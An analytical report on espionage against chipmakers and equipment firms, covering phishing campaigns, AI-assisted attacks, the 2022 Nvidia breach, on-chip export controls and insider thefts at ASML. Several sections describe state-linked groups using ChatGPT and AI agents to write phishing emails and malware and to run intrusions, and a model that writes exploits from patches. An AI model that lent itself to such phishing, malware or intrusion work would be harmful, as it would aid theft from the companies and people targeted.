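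Proofpoint had seen "only sporadic targeting" of the chip sector in earlier years, but in the four months from March 2025 it saw several groups target the sector. It attributes this to China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, which export controls have made more urgent. TeamT5 had also noticed more phishing emails, from a few groups, but told Reuters this was "not a wide or general phenomenon".

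The increase in phishing is probably real, since two companies saw it independently. It is harder to know whether intrusions also increased. Proofpoint mainly sees attacks that arrive by email. Newer groups have taken up phishing, but Proofpoint notes that many established Chinese groups have moved from email to attacking VPN gateways and other equipment at the edge of a company's network. Chimera's password logins would also have given an email filter little to catch. Chip firms may therefore have suffered as many break-ins before 2025 as after it, by routes that Proofpoint could not easily see.

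There is even less evidence of theft. Proofpoint does not report that any of the four groups took process knowledge, or any other file, from a chipmaker. It comes closest to confirming a foothold when it describes DropPitch's operators exploring computers after their malware had connected, which shows that the malware ran somewhere. But the group was targeting bank analysts, and Proofpoint does not specify whether the computers belonged to those analysts or to researchers running the malware to study it.

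Another group could still use a stolen login later. *Tall Tales* (2026), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab on the harassment of journalists and Chinese diaspora activists, links one of the phishing campaigns it describes to activity that Proofpoint had documented. Citizen Lab thinks the group responsible probably seeks only access to email accounts, perhaps as a civilian contractor, and leaves surveillance and other work to different groups. SparkyCarp's login theft would fit this arrangement. If chip espionage is divided the same way, the company that detects the phishing may never see what the next group does with the password.

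### ChatGPT and the phishing emails

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with DropPitch and with a group that the American security firm Volexity calls UTA0388. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users who wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor sector, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. In at least one case, someone reportedly used the same email address to open a ChatGPT account and send phishing messages.

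Several pieces of evidence tie DropPitch to UTA0388. Volexity, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), considers UTA0388's backdoor, GOVERSHELL, the successor to HealthKick. OpenAI found that some of the code its users were working on resembled both programs. CyCraft's *Attacking Asia with AI*, an analysis of UTA0388, lists three server addresses and two Taiwan-themed web domains that Proofpoint had attributed to DropPitch. Later investigators read earlier reports, so the published lists of technical traces are not fully independent, but the two names very probably refer to the same people, or to teams that work closely together.

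The users asked ChatGPT for short, polite emails from invented academics and business contacts, in English, Japanese and both simplified and traditional Chinese. They had it adjust the tone and use regional vocabulary, which matters in Taiwan because mainland phrasing can reveal where a writer is from. They also asked for help writing and debugging malware. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed the details of encrypting their traffic but then protected it with a single unchanging key. OpenAI concluded that they gained "incremental efficiency" but no new capability. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the crude malware Proofpoint had analysed supports it.

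Volexity found signs of heavier automation. According to OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025), it watched UTA0388 run dozens of campaigns in five languages over three months. Some of the messages made little sense. Volexity concluded with medium confidence that software had written and sent some of the messages with little or no human oversight. CyCraft adds that the group collected addresses indiscriminately, including those of former employees and sample addresses that had never worked, and that some attachments contained Buddhist chants or pornographic images. The users OpenAI banned had also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to gather addresses from web pages and write to each person about something likely to interest them. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

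Most of UTA0388's known campaigns concerned Asian politics. The evidence for a connection to the chip industry is OpenAI's description of the targets and DropPitch's emails to analysts. No AI-written email in these accounts is known to have given attackers access to a chipmaker's network.

Automation still raises the number of attempts, and a simple calculation shows why that matters. If each email independently has a probability p of giving the sender a foothold, the chance that at least one of n emails works is

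P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each email has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 2 per cent for two emails and about 55 per cent for 80. The true gain is smaller, because 80 similar emails are more likely to make someone suspicious, and one report to the security team can stop the rest. That risk used to force attackers to choose between sending a few careful emails and many careless ones. A model that can write 80 different, convincing emails and answer the replies makes that choice less necessary, though UTA0388's chants and invalid addresses suggest that models had not reached that point in 2025.

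### Intrusions run with AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model as an agent, able to carry out a series of steps by itself, against dozens of targets worldwide (Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* recounts the case). TrendAI's *How APTs Are Weaponizing Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 China-aligned groups used generative AI to improve exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws, and to build malware through repeated revision. State-backed groups as a whole used AI in more stages of their intrusions than in any earlier half-year TrendAI had tracked.

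The most detailed recent case comes from Taiwan but concerns government agencies, not chip firms. In July 2026 attackers combined manual work with AI agents such as Open Claw, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The day before the ministry's statement, the Israeli security company Dream published what appears to be an account of the same campaign, based on working files it had recovered from the agents. Over four days, it said, a team of agents extracted scores of officials' passwords, stole personnel records and scanned another agency for weaknesses. Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified the agencies as Taiwanese, and the records came from the justice ministry. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the digital ministry traced the attacks overseas but did not mention China.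 It also quotes Cris Thomas of the code-security firm Semgrep as saying that a capable person still chose the targets and set the objective.

DropPitch's operators had typed their commands by hand, with mistakes, a year earlier. If agents can do this work, a group needs fewer skilled people for each network it enters and can attack more networks at once. A chip firm's office network runs much the same software as a ministry's, so the method should work there too. It would help less in a fab's separate equipment network, because an agent would first have to find a way into it from the office network.

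Other operations in 2026 targeted people who shape chip policy. In July a Chinese group impersonated American policy figures and invited AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms to contribute to a fictitious Senate report on AI export controls, according to Proofpoint research described in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026). Proofpoint also reports that in the summer of 2025 TA415 similarly approached specialists in trade and US-China relations by posing as John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with China. Successful hackers would have learned about coming restrictions, and Chinese buyers could have used that information to stockpile chips before the restrictions took effect.

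### Claude Mythos Preview and the time left for patching

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguishes finding unknown software flaws from writing exploits for known ones.

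Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that would take professionals days. It completed the entire attack on one of these networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

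The gain in finding flaws is less certain. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. One early user quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said AI had already been finding more bugs than their colleagues could handle "for months if not years". For that user, the difficulty was checking and fixing the bugs without breaking anything.

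For a chip firm, the advance in exploit writing is the more worrying of the two. When a software maker releases a patch, an attacker can study what it changes, work out the flaw it repairs, and attack companies that have not yet installed it. Most cyberattacks exploit flaws of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos started from recent patches. It crashed Windows with 18 of 21 flaws and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It built another eight from 18 Firefox patches. A company that takes two weeks to test and install a patch could once hope that few attackers would have an exploit by then. Fabs find it especially hard to patch quickly, because many patches require downtime and an idle production line is very expensive.

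Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) adds that such models work best when a skilled person operates them. The need for skill limits amateurs more than it limits a group like APT41, whose members already know how attacks work.

Anthropic's restrictions on access may not have gained much time either. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, down from eight. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. If that lag holds for hacking, Chinese models would have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026.

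Defenders have the same tools, and some had them before attackers did. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Large chip firms can afford similar testing. A chemical supplier with a two-person IT department will find it harder, and its files include some of the process knowledge that fabs carefully protect.

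## The 2022 Nvidia breach and controls built into chips

Lapsus$, an extortion group, broke into Nvidia in February 2022 and stole files. It wanted attention and posted regular updates on the messaging service Telegram, unlike the intruders at NXP and the phishing groups of 2025, who tried to go unnoticed. It demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove a feature that slowed its graphics cards when their owners mined cryptocurrency. That feature was an early on-chip control, meaning something in a chip, its firmware (built-in software that runs its basic functions) or its driver that restricts or reports how the chip is used. American lawmakers now want similar controls to stop AI chips from reaching China. Such controls rely on secrets that the chip's designer must protect, so the theft of Nvidia's files is relevant to whether they would work.

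### What Nvidia confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

In a statement quoted in IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*, Nvidia said it learned of the breach on 23 February 2022. It said the intruders had taken employee credentials and "some Nvidia proprietary information" and had begun to leak it. Nvidia had found no sign of ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays) and expected no disruption to its business. ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* cites news reports that some of Nvidia's systems were offline for two days.

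Lapsus$ claimed to have about a terabyte of data, but Nvidia gave no figure in its statement. The group had published only about 20 gigabytes, or 2 per cent of what it claimed, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*.

The leak included more than 70,000 email addresses with scrambled passwords, and other hackers soon cracked many of the passwords. Nvidia had roughly 22,000 employees at the time, so the list probably included former staff, contractors and shared accounts. The company made every employee choose a new password, but the old ones could still work on any other account where people had reused them. Chimera had exploited the same kind of password reuse.

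The group also said Nvidia had hacked it back and encrypted its copy of the data, then said the attempt had failed. Nvidia did not respond to the claim, and ThreatDown thought it highly unlikely because American law forbids victims from hacking back.

Security companies first guessed that Lapsus$ came from South America, based on its victims and its fluent Spanish and Portuguese. In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers in England had taken part in the attack on Nvidia. The group typically got in by phishing, and it advertised online for employees willing to sell access. Nvidia, whose designs matter to American national security, had lost source code to a group with no known state backing.

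On 1 March 2022 Lapsus$ added a demand that Nvidia make its graphics drivers open source "from now on and forever". If Nvidia refused, the group would publish the design files of the company's recent chips that Friday, 4 March. No public release of those files is known.

### Two expired certificates

Among the 20 gigabytes were two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, along with the signing keys that belonged to them. A signing key is a secret number with which a firm marks software as its own. In RSA, a common signing scheme, the firm first reduces the file to a short numerical fingerprint h. It then computes the signature s from its secret number d:

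s = h^d mod n

("mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.) Anyone can check the signature with two public numbers, n and e, by testing whether

s^e mod n = h

A toy example has n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If the fingerprint is 2, the signature is the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 33, which is 29. To check the signature, a computer divides 29^3 = 24,389 by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the fingerprint. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out d from the public numbers, n and e. But the check does not show who signed a file, so a file that a thief signs with a stolen key passes just as one signed by Nvidia does.

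In the certificate, a company that Windows trusts vouches that the public numbers belong to Nvidia and states the dates when the certificate is valid. One of the leaked certificates was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Both still worked, because Windows accepted drivers signed with expired certificates. Microsoft had a reason to allow this, since people keep old hardware for years and its drivers would otherwise stop loading when their certificates expired.

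Security researchers soon found malware carrying Nvidia's signature, including copies of Cobalt Strike, password-stealing tools and remote-control programs. An attacker still had to get the file onto a computer and run it, but the signature made Windows less likely to block it. Disguising malware as a driver is particularly useful because drivers have more control over the machine than ordinary programs, including many security products.

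Microsoft could have revoked the certificates, but HotHardware points out that this risked blocking genuine Nvidia drivers too. Two other measures helped only the people who applied them. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, explained how administrators could restrict which Nvidia drivers their machines would load, and Florian Roth, a malware detection specialist, published a rule for spotting files signed with the two certificates.

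Nvidia no longer needed the old keys, so it could have avoided the problem by destroying them or moving them out of reach of its office network. The leaked keys were for Windows software. There is no public evidence that Nvidia also lost the separate keys it uses to sign its chips' firmware. Losing those would matter far more for on-chip controls.

### How the mining limit failed

Cryptocurrency miners earn money by having processors guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the hash rate is the number of guesses per second. By early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that Nvidia could not supply enough to gamers. In February, Nvidia introduced a limit on mining, called Lite Hash Rate (LHR), on a new card, the RTX 3060. The card detected when its owner was mining Ethereum and halved the hash rate. Nvidia extended the limit to its other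 gaming cards that year and said that a secure exchange between the driver, the firmware and the chip would keep owners from removing it.

The mining limit first failed in March 2021, when Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted it on some RTX 3060 cards. Later that year, independent programmers wrote mining software that recovered about 70 per cent of the full rate. Users could get around much of the limit before Lapsus$ stole anything from Nvidia.

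In May 2022, NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored the full mining rate on most of the cards Nvidia had limited. Four months later Ethereum switched to a system without mining, which left the limit with little purpose.

It is unknown whether the leak helped NiceHash, which did not publish its method, and no public evidence connects it to the stolen code. The timing fits, since about ten weeks separate the two events, and the leaked files included the source code of Nvidia's drivers. According to *Nvidia Hacked*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis on 3 March 2022, Lapsus$ used that code to build a driver without the limit and offered it for sale at $10, then at $1,000,000. The group said publicly that it would not release a bypass itself because it did not want to damage anyone's card, but that "any developer with a good brain" could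 make one from the leak. The leak could have contributed to recovering at most 30 of the 50 percentage points of hash rate that the limit removed, because miners had already recovered the other 20.

LHR was a hard case for an on-chip control because the card had to detect what its owner was doing, whereas a location check only has to establish where a chip is. Millions of people also had the cards at home and could make money by defeating the limit, and once one programmer had succeeded, everyone else could download the result. Smuggled AI chips have fewer holders, but these may be well-funded companies or a government, and an AI accelerator is worth far more than a gaming card.

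### The warning of a national security disaster

SemiAnalysis called the breach a disaster for Nvidia, other chip companies and the security of Western governments. It based this judgment partly on what Lapsus$ had already published and partly on what the group was threatening to publish.

The published material included driver source code for gaming and data-centre chips, AI software libraries, internal documentation, and the programs Nvidia uses to test and simulate its designs. It also contained configuration files for the next two generations of Nvidia's chips, Hopper and Lovelace. SemiAnalysis expected competitors to learn from these files what Nvidia would be selling well into 2024. It predicted that Chinese chip designers, unlike Western ones, would use the material and "catch up massively".

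SemiAnalysis underestimated how long Hopper would matter, since the H200 at the centre of the current American export rules is a Hopper chip. But the configurations were about to become public anyway. Nvidia presented Hopper on 22 March 2022, less than three weeks after the warning, and Lovelace that September. A rival gained some advance notice of how many computing units and how much memory each chip would have, but did not learn how to build the chips.

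The driver code may also have been less valuable than it seemed. In May 2022 Nvidia published part of its Linux driver as open source, a project that must have begun long before Lapsus$ demanded it. The company kept its more valuable software proprietary, including much of what programmers use to write AI code for its chips. The simulators were perhaps the most useful to a competitor, because they show how Nvidia's engineers compare design choices.

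The hackers threatened to release a 250-gigabyte folder that supposedly held the chips' Verilog, the source code that describes their logic. A designer can in principle adapt Verilog to another factory's production line more easily than a finished layout. SemiAnalysis suggested that a Chinese firm could rework the designs for the 14-nanometre node of SMIC, China's largest foundry. Hopper's size alone would have made that very difficult. Nvidia's V100, made on a comparable 12-nanometre process, has about 26 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, Hopper's 80 billion transistors would cover some 3,100 square millimetres, more than three times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A Chinese firm would have had to split the design across several dies or cut it down severely. SMIC has since reached 7-nanometre-class production, but Hopper's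 transistors would still not fit on one die made with that process.

SemiAnalysis cautioned that the folder might not be what Lapsus$ claimed. It noted that the files might be encrypted, and cited an earlier case in which a thief demanded $100 million for an AMD graphics chip's Verilog code, which turned out to be incomplete and unreadable.

No rival chip appears to have been publicly traced to the leak, but that is only modest evidence that nobody used it. Anyone could download the published files, Lapsus$ may have sold others privately, and borrowed ideas would be as hard to trace as in the NXP case. The massive catch-up that SemiAnalysis predicted is also hard to see. Huawei had already launched an accelerator, the Ascend 910, in 2019, so Chinese companies did not need the leak to start designing them. The scale of Nvidia's and AMD's licence requests in 2026 suggests that Chinese designers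 had not closed the gap. Limited access to advanced factories and memory explains much of that gap, so it is weak evidence of how useful the stolen designs were.

According to SemiAnalysis, Lapsus$ claimed to have full details of Falcon, the small processor inside Nvidia's chips that handles control and security functions. If the claim was true, the group knew a good deal about how those chips were secured in 2022. Nvidia has been replacing Falcon with newer controllers, so the information would be less useful against its current products.

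### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch AI chips that smugglers divert to China. At the start of December 2026 it was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills. He was the last person whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

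The Chip Security Act may not require anything inside a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version defines a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure, and includes periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose among these measures and would have a year to make exporters use one, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so a demanding on-chip control might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030. The final text may differ.

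The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

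By then Nvidia had built some of the technology. It announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The service monitors the health of a data centre's chips, checks their integrity and lets the operator prove which chips it has and where they are. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, it was largely optional until the end of November. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Operators can use the software's records in BIS audits.

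Nvidia made the announcement shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress about chips reaching China. Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. So far the software runs on only slightly more than 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number of H200-class chips that BIS had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May. The new requirement also doesn't apply to companies that buy chips for their own use, and smugglers have no reason to install the software.

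### Location checks

The strictest option in the Chip Security Act is a location check by "ping". A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time t that this takes sets an upper limit on the distance d between them:

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre, where light is slower. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer.

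The check depends on each chip signing its answer with its own secret key, so that the server can be sure which chip answered. The most damaging thing a thief could steal would therefore be a list of these keys, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The designer can avoid keeping such a list by having each chip generate its key internally and never release it. The factory then needs to record only the matching public key, which is useless to a thief. Someone who extracted the secret key from one chip in a laboratory could impersonate only that chip.

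A second danger is theft of the key the designer uses to certify chips as genuine. A thief could use it to invent chips and have them report from approved addresses. The factory's production records are a defence, because a server can reject any chip whose number is not in them.

Customer records also need protection. The server can detect that a chip has stopped reporting only if it has a record that the chip should be reporting, and an investigator needs to know who bought it. An intruder who copied these records would learn which customers the designer was checking and could steer purchases towards the others. Altering the records could hide a missing chip. An extortion claim against Nvidia in December 2026 makes the security of its files a current concern. Offline copies of the records and a separate government register would limit the damage. The committee version of the Chip Security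 Act lets the Commerce Department keep such a register but does not require it, which Rehman criticises.

Physical inspections are the best protection against all of these thefts, because counting chips in a data centre does not rely on the designer's keys. Nvidia already checks some customers' sites after delivery. In July 2026 it reportedly sent inspectors to customers in Asia and cut its list of authorised buyers there (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). But inspections are slow and expensive, and Rehman objects that the Act calls only for "periodic" ones. An operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspector arrives, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice.

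### Usage reports

A location check cannot reveal who is using a chip, and this has mattered more since the remote-access rule of November 2026. For a usage report, the chip or its driver would record how much work the chip had done, over what period and with how many other chips. An auditor could compare this record with the cloud company's bills. The report could not identify the customer, who is named in the rental contract, but it could show that the company had rented out far more computing power than it had declared.

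These controls depend on the chip designer keeping its firmware signing key secret. When an AI chip starts up, permanent code inside it checks the firmware's signature and should refuse to run firmware without a valid one. An operator with the stolen key could install firmware that reports whatever the operator likes, and the chip would accept it as genuine, much as Windows accepted malware signed with the certificates stolen from Nvidia.

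Designers can keep a signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without ever releasing the key. An intruder who controlled the network might still get the module to sign something, but only until they lost access. Requiring several people to approve each signature makes even that difficult. The module would also have helped against Lapsus$, whose members copied files and left.

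Stolen firmware source code is less serious. Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the keys, and a well-designed chip would stay secure if its code were published. In practice, code contains mistakes, and a thief who can read it finds them sooner. That head start is more valuable when AI models can turn known flaws into working attacks within hours. The designer can fix most mistakes with an update, and can publish the code for outside experts to examine before a thief does.

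Mistakes in the permanent start-up code are worse because no update can fix them. In 2018 researchers disclosed one in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw let owners run software that Nintendo had not approved, and the companies could fix it only in newly made units. A similar flaw in an AI accelerator would let an operator falsify usage reports for as long as the chip lasted. An auditor would then have only physical evidence, such as the data centre's electricity consumption.

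### Licences that expire

According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further than the Chip Security Act by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. In the strongest form of this idea, each licence lasts for a fixed time and the chip stops or slows down when it runs out. A regulator could then stop or slow a smuggled chip without finding it, by declining to renew its licence.

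With a 30-day licence, a diverted chip works for at most 30 days after its last renewal. But an issuer licensing a million chips would have to renew more than 33,000 licences a day, and a long server outage would shut down legitimate data centres. A one-year licence is easier to manage but gives a smuggler up to a year of use.

A single theft could do more damage to chip licensing than to any other control under discussion. Whoever stole the key that signs the licences could issue permanent ones for any chip that accepts that key, including every such chip already in China. The obvious precautions are to keep the key in secure hardware and to use a different key for each group of chips, so that one theft does not affect them all.

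Replacing a stolen key protects only chips that have yet to leave the factory and those whose owners cooperate. A designer can build several public keys into a chip and retire one with an update, much as Microsoft can revoke a certificate. But a smuggler does not install the update, so the smuggler's chips go on accepting licences signed with the stolen key. The control therefore fails on diverted chips, the ones it was aimed at. The Windows case showed a milder version of the same weakness. Nvidia's certificates had expired years earlier, but the machines that checked them did not enforce the date.

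### China's complaints about back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a device. Chinese officials also objected to the American proposals for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. When Nvidia launched its location software that December, it said the service had no "kill switch" for disabling customers' chips (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*).

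China's recent public objections have been broader. When senators moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill in July 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. The embassy did not mention back doors in the statement as quoted by Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, but Beijing has not publicly withdrawn the earlier complaint.

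The complaint applies more to some controls than to others. Software that an operator installs knowingly, and that only reports a location, is not a back door in the usual sense. An expiring licence, however, is openly designed to let a foreign company or government shut down a data centre. Buyers in friendly countries might dislike that too, and the 2022 breach gives them another reason to. A thief with a firmware key could use it to disable chips as well as to remove their restrictions, so customers would be trusting Nvidia to keep criminals and hostile states out of its systems for as long as they used the hardware.

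On-chip controls could drive buyers to chips without them, such as Huawei's accelerators, which have no American location check or licence. The Chinese government already wants its companies to buy Huawei's chips. The controls therefore work best while Nvidia's products remain much better or more plentiful than the alternatives.

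## Intrusions and data theft at equipment makers

Huawei's accelerators come from Chinese fabs that depend on foreign machines. ASML scanners already installed in those fabs produce every advanced chip China makes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Copying the scanners would remove one of the main limits on China's supply of AI chips. Extortionists have attacked equipment makers such as Advantest and MKS, and Taiwanese prosecutors tied a former Tokyo Electron employee to a theft from TSMC. Spies and insiders have also targeted the designs of the machines.

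### Two break-ins in South Korea

On 4 March 2024 South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) announced that North Korean hackers had broken into at least two South Korean makers of chipmaking equipment. The intruders stole product design drawings and photographs of the firms' facilities. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2024) dates the break-ins to December 2023 and February 2024, as does Cybersecurity Help's *North Korean hackers compromised at least two semiconductor firms in South Korea*. IT Brew's *North Korea targets South Korean chip makers with cyberattacks* (2024) puts both in December, probably by mistake.

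The hackers looked for companies with internet-facing servers that had known weaknesses. Once inside, they mainly used tools already on the victims' systems, a method called living off the land, according to The Record's *South Korea says semiconductor industry targeted by cyber-spies from North*. Chimera had similarly hidden among ordinary staff activity. IT Brew identifies the servers as one firm's configuration management server and the other's security policy server. A configuration management server typically stores successive versions of a product's drawings and software, so it is an obvious place to look for designs. A security policy server sends security rules to staff computers, so an intruder who controls it may be able to weaken protection on all of them.

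The NIS inferred from what the hackers took that North Korea "may have begun preparing to produce its own semiconductors", because sanctions made chips hard to buy and its satellites and missiles needed more of them. The inference is plausible, since many weapons run on chips from decades-old nodes, so even drawings of an outdated machine could help. But a fab needs many kinds of machine, and the NIS did not name the two firms, so outsiders cannot tell which kinds the drawings describe. There is no public sign that North Korea has built any of these machines.

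### The 2015 intrusion at ASML

ASML's best-documented intrusion became public in early 2015. In a statement dated 1 March, ASML (2015) said that intruders had gained unauthorised access to a limited part of its IT systems and that it had discovered this soon afterwards. The intruders seemed to have reached only a small amount of data. ASML had found no evidence that they had compromised valuable files belonging to it, its customers or its suppliers, and it was not certain who they were.

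Anonymous sources inside ASML told the Dutch news site Tweakers that Chinese state hackers were responsible, according to Silicon UK's *ASML Admits Data Breach*. ASML did not confirm this. It issued its statement within days of the Tweakers story, while still investigating, so its reassurance about the files was provisional. The short time the intruder spent in the network is better evidence that the damage was small, although the intruder in CyCraft's Case A needed only two days to copy a company's whole password database.

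Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, write that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times. They add that ASML's annual report for 2023 described more frequent attacks. They think a determined, state-backed hacking campaign would probably overwhelm the company's defences. These claims do not establish that an intruder has ever stolen the design of a machine from ASML.

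### Three insider thefts at ASML

Employees carried out the other known thefts from ASML. In 2015, staff at its software subsidiary in Silicon Valley copied large files onto USB sticks. Tom's Hardware's *ASML Defends Chinese Government Following Espionage Accusations* reports that employees from China and South Korea took part, and that ASML rejected a Dutch newspaper's description of the theft as Chinese espionage. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019. The defendant filed for bankruptcy but still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents cited in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). This later support does not show that the Chinese government ordered the theft.

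The theft of software from ASML's subsidiary may have been the easiest of the ASML thefts to profit from. The software helps chipmakers get the best results from their scanners, partly by predicting how a pattern will print and correcting the mask accordingly. It runs on ordinary computers, so a thief doesn't need a factory to use it, and Chinese fabs already own many of the scanners.

ASML disclosed a second insider theft in February 2023. A former employee in China had taken "data relating to proprietary technology", according to the company's annual report, quoted in Clarke's *ASML admits Chinese data theft may have broken export controls*. Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Discloses Potential Export Violations, Not Expecting Dutch Controls for 'Months'* (2023) reports that ASML began an internal review and warned that the theft might have violated export controls. ASML therefore faced possible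 legal trouble even though it was the victim. It did not consider the incident material to its business but, as with NXP, that does not show how useful the data was to a rival.

In the third case, a Rotterdam court sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer, German A., to three years in prison on 10 July 2025 for breaking sanctions and embezzling trade secrets. He had worked for several chip companies, including ASML and NXP, between 2015 and 2024. Prosecutors had asked for four years, but the court could not establish that anyone had paid him, according to AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025).

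Between January 2023 and August 2024, a former ASML employee used Google Drive and Telegram to share files with a person in Russia. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) describes the files as information for setting up chip production lines, which is closer to process knowledge than to the design of a scanner. He had also entered parts of his employers' networks without permission for more than four years, according to Bulin's *A man who shared technological information with Russians was convicted*, but this was still insider theft because he started from an employee's position.

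The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks. He admitted keeping technical documents at home but said they were for his own use. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD had reported in December 2024 that he was in contact with a member of Russian intelligence, according to Computable.

Some of the files were out of date, but the judges considered this irrelevant. Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, translates their reasoning that old information "can be of great value" to a country with much less knowledge. That makes sense for Russia, which has little advanced chipmaking and could gain from methods that TSMC abandoned years ago. But the judges were explaining why the offence was serious, and they did not find that a Russian fab had used the files.

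Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China's "extensive espionage programmes" to obtain Western technology included recruiting scientists and employees of high-tech companies. All the known thefts from ASML with confirmed losses involved insiders. But companies may find it easier to identify an employee than a skilled intruder, so these cases are a poor guide to how often each method succeeds.

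### What a stolen machine design is worth

An engineer who wants to copy a scanner could learn different things from drawings, software and service manuals. A drawing specifies a part's shape, its material and how far each dimension may vary, so the engineer doesn't have to measure a real part and guess which dimensions matter. But a drawing seldom shows how to make the part that accurately.

An EUV scanner relies on millions of lines of code, some of which keep the mask and the wafer aligned while both are moving. The source code would show a copyist what the machine measures and how it corrects errors. But ASML wrote the code for its own sensors and motors, so anyone who used other parts would have to rewrite and retune much of it.

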